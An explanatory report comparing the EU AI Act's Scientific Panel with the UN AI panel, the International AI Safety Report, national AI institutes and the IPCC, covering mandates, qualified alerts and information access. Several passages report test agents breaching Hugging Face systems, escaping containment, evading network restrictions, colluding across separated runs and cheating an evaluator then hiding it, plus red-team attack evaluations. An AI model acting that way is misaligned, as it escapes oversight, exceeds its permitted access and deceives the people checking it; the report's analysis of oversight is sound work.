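# The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel compared with other scientific advisory bodies on AI

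## The five kinds of body and how each was set up

The EU Scientific Panel is a body of 60 independent experts who advise the European Commission on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can formally warn it about their risks. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created the panel, and the Commission appointed its first members on 1 June 2026. Other groups of scientists already had similar jobs. A team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence on advanced AI. The United Nations appointed its own panel of 40 experts (the UN Panel) in February 2026. Since 2023, several countries have also run AI institutes, government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. The usual model for international scientific advice is the Intergovernmental Panel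 on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988.

For each of these bodies, the practical question is whom scientists can tell when they believe an AI model is dangerous, and whether anyone must then act. A real case arose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. During the evaluation, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Panel's experts concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control such agents. Whether anyone must act on such a conclusion depends on which body reaches it.

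### The EU law in brief

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the unofficial copy in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, these are models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however their developers market them. The company that develops a model and puts it on the market, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is its provider.

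The definition leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exception could matter a good deal for the summer's incidents, which began in testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers contest the Act's reach (*'AI must remain under human direction'*).

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), their providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model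 whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of registered users. Designation requires technical judgement, and one of the EU Scientific Panel's jobs is to advise on classification.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, two months after the experts took up their posts. It can demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model and request changes. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups ask the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, for full enforcement of the Act, including fines and the removal of models from the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of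 these powers in mid-October.

### The EU Scientific Panel and its neighbours

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the EU Scientific Panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its working rules. The European Commission chooses up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of a government or employer. It must choose at least one and at most three nationals from each EU country and each non-EU country in the European Economic Area, provided that suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The rest can come from anywhere, and they include Canadians, Americans and a Chinese researcher.

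In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the European Commission sought experts to help both the AI Office and national authorities. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, but the appointments took until June 2026. According to the Commission, most of the 60 members work at universities, and the others work at organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

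The Scientific Panel's experts have no regular publication to produce like the International AI Safety Report. They advise the AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal and reasoned warning that the Office must evaluate. Their work is at an early stage. They held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over AI models, and afterwards contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. They first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows them still settling the scope of their initial work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

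The AI Act also provides for an Advisory Forum and an AI Board, which are easy to confuse with the EU Scientific Panel. The Advisory Forum is made up of stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia, so commercial interests have a recognised place in it. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) adds that some EU agencies and standardisation bodies have a permanent role. The Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that at the forum's meeting of 16 November, members elected a co-chair from a Portuguese analytics company for the commercial side and one from a digital rights organisation for the non-commercial side.

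The member states sit on the AI Board. The Irish presidency of the EU Council chaired its November meeting, and under new rules its members will elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Companies can give their views on the AI Act through the Advisory Forum and governments can do so through the AI Board, while members of the EU Scientific Panel are supposed to represent neither.

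### The international bodies

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. The report is a publication rather than a standing institution, and its contributors have no fixed term of office. Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed. They include an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The team narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities,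 partly to complement the work of the UN Panel.

The UN Panel was set up more formally. A temporary advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel on AI in 2024, and member states took up the idea that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, set out the details on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General recommends candidates and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

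The UN Panel's first term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), but the General Assembly may decide in 2027, before that term ends, whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. Its experts must give the UN one report a year on non-military AI and may also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) dates their preliminary report to 1 July, less than five months after their appointment. Their first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, followed on 21 September.

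The IPCC is the precedent people usually cite for bodies of this kind. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, which elect a bureau of scientists for each assessment cycle of roughly five to seven years. The bureau selects the authors, who work as volunteers. The seventh cycle began in 2023 and is still under way.

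In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that climate and biodiversity show what science can achieve when political legitimacy and scientific credibility are in balance. But the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years is too slow for AI. A climate-style assessment begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 might still be unfinished. The UN Panel's designers kept the global assessment but made it annual, and they gave individual experts the seats that governments occupy at the IPCC.

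### The AI institutes

The AI institutes, unlike the other bodies, test models with their own staff. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. National governments set up the institutes, pay for them and appoint their heads, so they have no common founding act, size or term. They publish research and test results and brief governments directly. Their technical capacity does not give them legal power. According to an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the UK institute's approach depends on the goodwill of providers, whereas the EU's AI Office has a legal basis for demanding oversight.

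| Body | Founding act | Size | Term | Who appoints | Main product | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | AI Act, Article 68 (2024); Implementing Regulation 2025/454 | 60, the legal maximum | 2 years, renewable | European Commission | Advice to the AI Office; qualified alerts | In office since 1 June 2026; scoping its initial work |
| International AI Safety Report | Mandate from the Bletchley summit (2023) | Over 100 experts, of whom over 30 write | None fixed | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | Recurring report | Second edition published in February 2026 |
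| UN Panel | Global Digital Compact (2024); resolution 79/325 (2025) | 40 | 3 years | UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Annual report; thematic briefs | Preliminary report and first brief published |
| AI institutes | Separate national decisions, from 2023 | Varies by country | None in common | National governments | Model tests and research | UK and US institutes working under new names |
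| IPCC | Decision of two UN agencies (1988) | 195 member governments | Bureau elected for each cycle | Governments elect the bureau; the bureau selects authors | Assessment reports | Seventh assessment cycle under way |

### The same people in different seats

At least ten of the EU Scientific Panel's 60 members also contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, the most prominent example, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Maksym Andriushchenko led a chapter of the report's second edition, Charlotte Stix belonged to its writing group, and Fredrik Heintz was a senior adviser. Six more, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, reviewed it informally.

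The UN Panel's membership is more distinct. Going by the UN's *Panel Members*, Bengio is the only person on both it and the EU Scientific Panel, although two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Its membership is also broader, with specialists in children's rights, health and development alongside the computer scientists.

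The leadership of these bodies overlaps enough that expertise cannot be the main difference between them. Suppose Bengio concludes that a model is dangerous. If he writes this in the International AI Safety Report, or the UN Panel publishes it in a brief, governments may do nothing. If a majority of the EU Scientific Panel adopts the same conclusion as a qualified alert, the AI Office is legally required to evaluate it, even though the scientist and the evidence are the same.

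Comparing the bodies therefore means comparing their mandate, binding effect and independence. A body's mandate is the task its founders gave it. Its binding effect is what others are legally obliged to do in response to its statements. Its independence is its members' freedom to reach and publish conclusions without direction or pressure from the companies they assess or the governments that appoint them.

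## What each body is asked to do and what it may see

Scientific advice on AI can mean summarising published research so that governments start from the same facts, testing models, or advising a regulator on a particular case, such as whether a new model should fall under stricter rules. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report summarise research, as the IPCC does for climate. The AI institutes test models. The EU Scientific Panel mainly advises a regulator, although its members may also test models on the Commission's behalf.

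### The EU Scientific Panel's tasks

Article 68(3) of the AI Act lists the EU Scientific Panel's tasks, all of which support the people who enforce the law. The experts alert the AI Office to "possible systemic risks at Union level" (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) and help develop methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

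The panel also advises on which models to classify as having systemic risk. This advice matters most for models that fall below the law's computing threshold. If one of them performs as well as models above the threshold, the panel could advise the Commission on whether its capabilities really are equivalent, and so whether to designate it.

The experts can also help national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check whether AI systems comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, an authority applies through the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The Office also considers how much capacity the experts have and whether every member state would still have access to them. If the Office approves the request, the Commission appoints two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the task.

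So far the AI Office has largely set the agenda. At the meeting of 23 November, its staff presented the priorities on which they need scientific input and invited members to propose other topics, according to the European Commission. The members then discussed the scope of their first work, which includes evaluation methods, loss of control and socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

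The implementing regulation lets members start a qualified alert or another task on their own initiative. If at least three members ask, the chair can request a hearing with outside stakeholders to gather evidence. The hearing's conclusions must be public.

Some members might also test models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model when a provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance with the law, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, including members of the EU Scientific Panel. Panel members appointed this way would work for the Commission, which must remove them from any panel task on which the appointment could compromise their impartiality.

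### The UN Panel's mandate and first publications

The UN Panel has a much wider subject. Its 40 members assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, including in schools, farms and labour markets as well as from the most advanced models. But the UN General Assembly asked them to work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and gave them no power to test models or demand documents. They present their annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

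The UN Panel's report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula familiar from the IPCC. Scientists describe a problem and the possible responses, and governments choose between them. The panel's members can write, for example, that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, but they are not supposed to recommend that governments ban such agents.

The General Assembly also excluded military AI. The UN Panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) reads this exclusion as covering more than weapons systems. Its preliminary report of July 2026 also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. The line between military and civilian use will be hard to draw for general-purpose models, since the same model can help a company patch its software and an army attack a network.

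The preliminary report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to culture and child safety. The members found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and some models may detect when they are being tested. Existing oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents.

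Much of the report is about who controls AI and who benefits from it. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but developers have built it for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

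The members also listed questions they could not answer, including whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies and how far AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence of how well these work. The United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

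Critics doubt that such a report can be neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the members' definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that this is a political choice. The definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention developers, but elsewhere the members write that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. So the criticism is fair to the definition but less so to the report as a whole. The members also come close to prescribing policy in places, as when they write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

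The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs between annual reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, deals with the Hugging Face breach. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. It describes agents that got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel made no recommendations. It reviewed risk management in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and offered these approaches as options.

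Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to both the choice of case and its treatment. They see the breach as a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight that the members presented as a technical problem with the agents. They wanted more emphasis on legal liability. The brief does discuss liability and difficulties such as proving causation. The members could have said more without breaching their mandate, because describing an option does not amount to recommending it.

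The second brief covers what countries need to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network summarised the findings in a notice dated 20 November, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Countries can benefit without developing their own frontier models, and tools for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. However, users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

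### The International AI Safety Report's scope and findings

The International AI Safety Report is narrower. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Like the UN Panel, it does not recommend policies.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio's team found that capabilities had kept improving, but unevenly. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but failed at some tasks that look simple. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The team also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

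The two publications overlap. The UN Panel's members cite the International AI Safety Report for one of their central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have too little evidence if they act early but may be too late if they wait. A finance ministry in a country without an AI industry will find more about jobs and access to AI in the UN Panel's work. An official who has to judge a company's safeguards will probably get more from the International AI Safety Report.

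### How the AI institutes test models

The AI institutes produce some of the evidence that the other bodies summarise. Before releasing a new model, a developer may give an institute's staff access to it. The staff check whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and how easily they can get around its safeguards. The developer then has a chance to fix any problems they find.

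After a release, the staff can test the public version, as well as models from developers who gave them no early access. In 2025, for example, the American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need the company's cooperation because anyone could download the models.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected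 company. But the evaluation gave governments a direct measurement within days of the model's announcement, which a review of published research could not have done.

### Who may see unpublished information

AI companies hold much of the evidence that the scientists on all these bodies need, including internal test results and incident records. The EU Scientific Panel has a limited legal route to this material. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission requests information from providers, and the panel's experts have to persuade it to do so because they cannot send a request themselves.

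Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the rapporteur for a task makes the request for information from a provider, and at least one third of the panel's members (20 of the present 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it asks for more details, the two weeks start when it receives them. If it refuses, it must give reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to send, and the experts then have to wait for the provider's answer.

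Suppose a rapporteur wants OpenAI's records of agents that left a test environment, 20 panel members back the request, the AI Office approves it and OpenAI hands over the records. The AI Office can still withhold them from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. Otherwise, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read them, and only for a limited time. At least 17 of the 20 members who backed the request will not see them. If the panel then considers a qualified alert, which needs a majority, most members will have to rely on what the rapporteur and contributors can tell them about the records.

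It is also unclear how well this route suits inquiries that members start themselves. Only a rapporteur can make a request, and the regulation leaves appointing one to the Commission and the secretariat, which the Commission staffs. Members who suspect a problem may therefore need the Commission's help before they can formally ask for documents.

This autumn the experts took the simpler route of contributing questions to requests that the AI Office was sending to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the regulation's access rules cover only information that the Commission requests on the experts' behalf, so they do not settle whether the experts may read the answers to the AI Office's own requests.

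Members whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model could see much more. The European Commission says it can request access through an API, which lets software send queries to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. Access beyond an API matters because some methods of detecting hidden behaviour need a model's internals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of programs that read a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest.

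The AI institutes often get access earlier, but with less legal backing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The US government continued to rely on voluntary agreements when it renamed the institute in 2025. The British institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Such agreements don't let an institute fine a company for withholding a model. In July 2026, the UN Panel's members found that, despite some mandatory disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

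Voluntary access still has one advantage over the EU's powers. A company can show an institute a model it has not yet put on the market, whereas lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies to such models.

The international reports rely mostly on public evidence. The UN Panel could analyse the Hugging Face breach in detail because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed a good deal about it and METR had investigated. If OpenAI had kept the incident quiet, the Panel would have had no power to find out about it.

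### Whether the IPCC is too slow a model for AI

There is a good case for copying the IPCC, which reviews a whole field of research, invites comments on its drafts and states how confident it is in each finding. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. A slow process helps with both, because critics can raise objections before publication. A global assessment also helps countries with no AI companies or testing staff. The United Nations points out that all member states receive the UN Panel's findings at the same time, whatever their level of technological development.

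An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. This works for climate science because the basic physics does not change in that time, but AI systems do. The UN Panel's members cite a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. An assessment on the IPCC's timetable would mostly describe systems that people no longer use.

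The IPCC publishes special reports between its main assessments, but these also take years. Governments asked for one on global warming of 1.5°C in December 2015 and received it in October 2018.

The newer bodies have responded by publishing annually and adding shorter updates. Bengio's team issued two updates in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions of its report, because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. One covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the other covered safeguards and risk management.

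The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach is a good test of this approach. The breach happened in July, the same month as the preliminary report, so on an annual timetable the members' analysis would have waited until 2027. They published it on 21 September. In the UN press release, Bengio named three conditions that researchers have long seen as dangerous in combination: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

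The UN Panel produced the brief quickly, but issued it as an "advance unedited version" and based much of it on a single incident. Annual reports also go out of date. If the length of those software tasks keeps doubling every four to seven months, the tasks will be between three and eight times as long by the next report. A government can accept that delay when it is drafting a law or planning a budget. If a dangerous model is already in use, even two months may be too long, and the government will need its own testers or a regulator with the power to demand answers.

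## What must happen when each body speaks

The binding effect of scientific advice varies. At the weakest level, a body may publish its findings and everyone else may ignore them. At the next level, someone must consider them. Above that, a finding triggers a legal procedure that can end in an order to a company. At the strongest level, the body can issue that order itself.

None of the five bodies can give orders through its scientific advice. The EU Scientific Panel comes closest, because the AI Office must evaluate its qualified alerts and decide whether to use its own powers. The AI institutes are part of government, but neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to fix a model or hold it back. The AI Office, which also belongs to the international network of AI institutes, can give orders, but it does so as the regulator under the AI Act rather than as a scientific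 adviser.

### How a qualified alert works

Article 90 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Scientific Panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The panel does not need proof, but its suspicion must concern a particular model. A general warning that AI agents are becoming harder to control would not qualify.

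The alert must set out the relevant facts and the experts' reasons, and name a point of contact at the provider. The experts can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves.

The panel can issue an alert only if a majority of all its members agree, currently 31 of 60, so a vote of 30 to 15 in favour would fail. The European Commission justifies this threshold by the possible consequences for the provider. The panel's rules of procedure may make this threshold easier to reach in practice, because they can provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing.

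The AI Office then has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to decide what to do. If an alert arrives on 1 March, the decision is due by 15 March. But if the Office asks for more information on 10 March and the experts supply it on 24 March, the deadline moves to 7 April. The implementing regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask for more information.

At the end of this period, the Office either closes the alert or launches measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. Before launching measures, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented. A rapporteur and two contributors from the EU Scientific Panel then advise the Commission on the measures. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it does require reasons when the Office refuses the experts' request for information.

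The AI Office must evaluate an alert but need not act on it. The European Commission's *Recital 163* is worded more strongly, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals explain a law and do not create duties of their own, and Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Office can also use all of these powers without an alert. An alert adds a deadline and a formal record that most of the experts were worried.

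The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists amendments that postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. It lists no change to the alert procedure.

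### What the AI Office can do with an alert

An alert can lead to four kinds of action.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Designate a model as having systemic risk | The model's capabilities or impact match those of models that already fall into the class |
| 91 | Request documents and information from the provider | The request states its legal basis and purpose |
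| 92 | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or outside experts | The provider's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern |

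Once the Commission designates a model, the Act's heavier duties apply to its provider, which can ask for a reassessment only after six months.

The measures in Article 93 are worded as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers take time to use. Even if the AI Office decides within two weeks that an alert deserves action, it may first request documents and then carry out an evaluation before asking for any new safeguards. The two-week limit applies only to the initial decision to act.

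*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) includes interviews with two people who raise further doubts. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can tell the regulator it has shut down one model and is now using another. If the new model has the same fault, withdrawing the old one does little good.

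### The EU's response to the incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The EU Scientific Panel's members were already in office and could have issued an alert on their own initiative. There is no public sign that they have issued one, about these incidents or anything else, and the Commission's accounts of their meetings mention none.

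The AI Office acted without an alert. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The experts' special meeting on loss of control came more than six weeks later. Constantin reports that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

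The experts held the special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Besides the incidents, the European Commission lists two subjects: how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts warned her that leading companies were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended.

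The warning about unreported incidents had some basis. Soares reported in September that the Commission had acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report required by the AI Act on an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The experts contributed questions to these requests. According to the European Commission, the companies had to account for every case in which a model had breached containment. The Commission also asked whether the EU was affected and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, safety and security.

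This informal route had advantages over an alert, because the experts did not need 31 votes or a complete file on a particular model, and their questions could cover incidents that nobody outside the companies knew about. But the AI Office had no duty to use the questions, and the Commission has not published which ones came from the experts, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made. The arrangement works as long as the Office wants the experts' help. If the Office were reluctant to act, an alert would matter more, because the experts could use it to force the Office to decide.

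*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could start that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

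### Whether the AI Act covers testing before release

Any investigation will run into a legal dispute because the summer's incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* explains that the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

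Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that lawyers have no clear consensus on models still in testing. But he describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and an escaped test model fits badly into such a law.

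The Commission has given two versions of its position. In September it told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because the risks it requires providers to assess include those from a model's development. In October, an unnamed official told Euronews, more narrowly, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

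Under the September version, a company could break the law by testing a dangerous model in a badly secured environment, even if nothing escaped, whereas under the October version the Commission would have to wait for an escape that affected the EU. The people who spoke to Bloomberg seem closer to the September version, because according to Stanciuc they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

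The exemption in Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Although Hugging Face is a real company with real customers, OpenAI did not set out to test its agents on it, so the exception probably does not cover the breach.

Models that companies use internally raise a related problem. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that the exclusion ends once a company deploys a model, even if only for its own staff. But it notes that this is somewhat uncertain for general-purpose models, because the Act's provision on them mentions only placing a model on the market.

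The lawyers have the stronger argument when a company tests a model and nothing leaves the test environment. If an agent breaks into a service that people in the EU use, the Commission's reading is reasonable, though the text does not clearly support it. No court has ruled on the question. The uncertainty weakens the qualified alert before a model's release, when it could do the most good. If 31 experts warned about a model at that stage, the AI Office would have to evaluate their alert but might conclude that it had no power over the model.

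### What follows when the other AI bodies speak

The UN Panel is guaranteed an audience at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the EU wants the panel's annual report to influence the discussions there. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls for discussions to rest on a "credible, independent scientific baseline". But no government has to reply to the report or explain why it disagrees.

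The same goes for companies. When the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach in September, OpenAI was free to ignore it. A month later the AI Office asked OpenAI about the same kind of incident, and the company could be fined for a misleading answer.

The International AI Safety Report has even less formal effect, because no government has promised to respond to its findings. Its influence depends on others using it. The EU's Scientific Panel, for example, could cite its evidence in an alert.

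The AI institutes have no more legal force, yet their findings have changed products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

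The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company changed its software and monitoring in response. That month, Anthropic also said the two institutes' tests had led it to restructure some of its safeguards.

No EU procedure could have produced a fix in one day. But OpenAI wanted to repair these flaws, which threatened its customers and cost little to correct. A finding that a company should delay a profitable model by six months would be a much harder test. If the company refused, the institute could only publish its results or tell its government.

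### How IPCC findings acquire legal weight

The IPCC cannot give orders either, and no government has to cut its emissions because of an IPCC report. But its findings have gained considerable legal weight over time because governments and courts have built them into binding rules.

Climate negotiations were the first route. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires countries to count their emissions using methods the IPCC has accepted. This scientific guidance has direct legal consequences, but only because governments chose to write it into a treaty.

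Governments can also resist endorsing a report. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. Three years later, in Glasgow, governments accepted one of the report's central findings, that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030.

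Courts have gone further and made a scientific body's figure binding. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order in the Urgenda case requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges took that figure from the bottom of a range for developed countries in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, though the scientists had not told the Netherlands to do anything.

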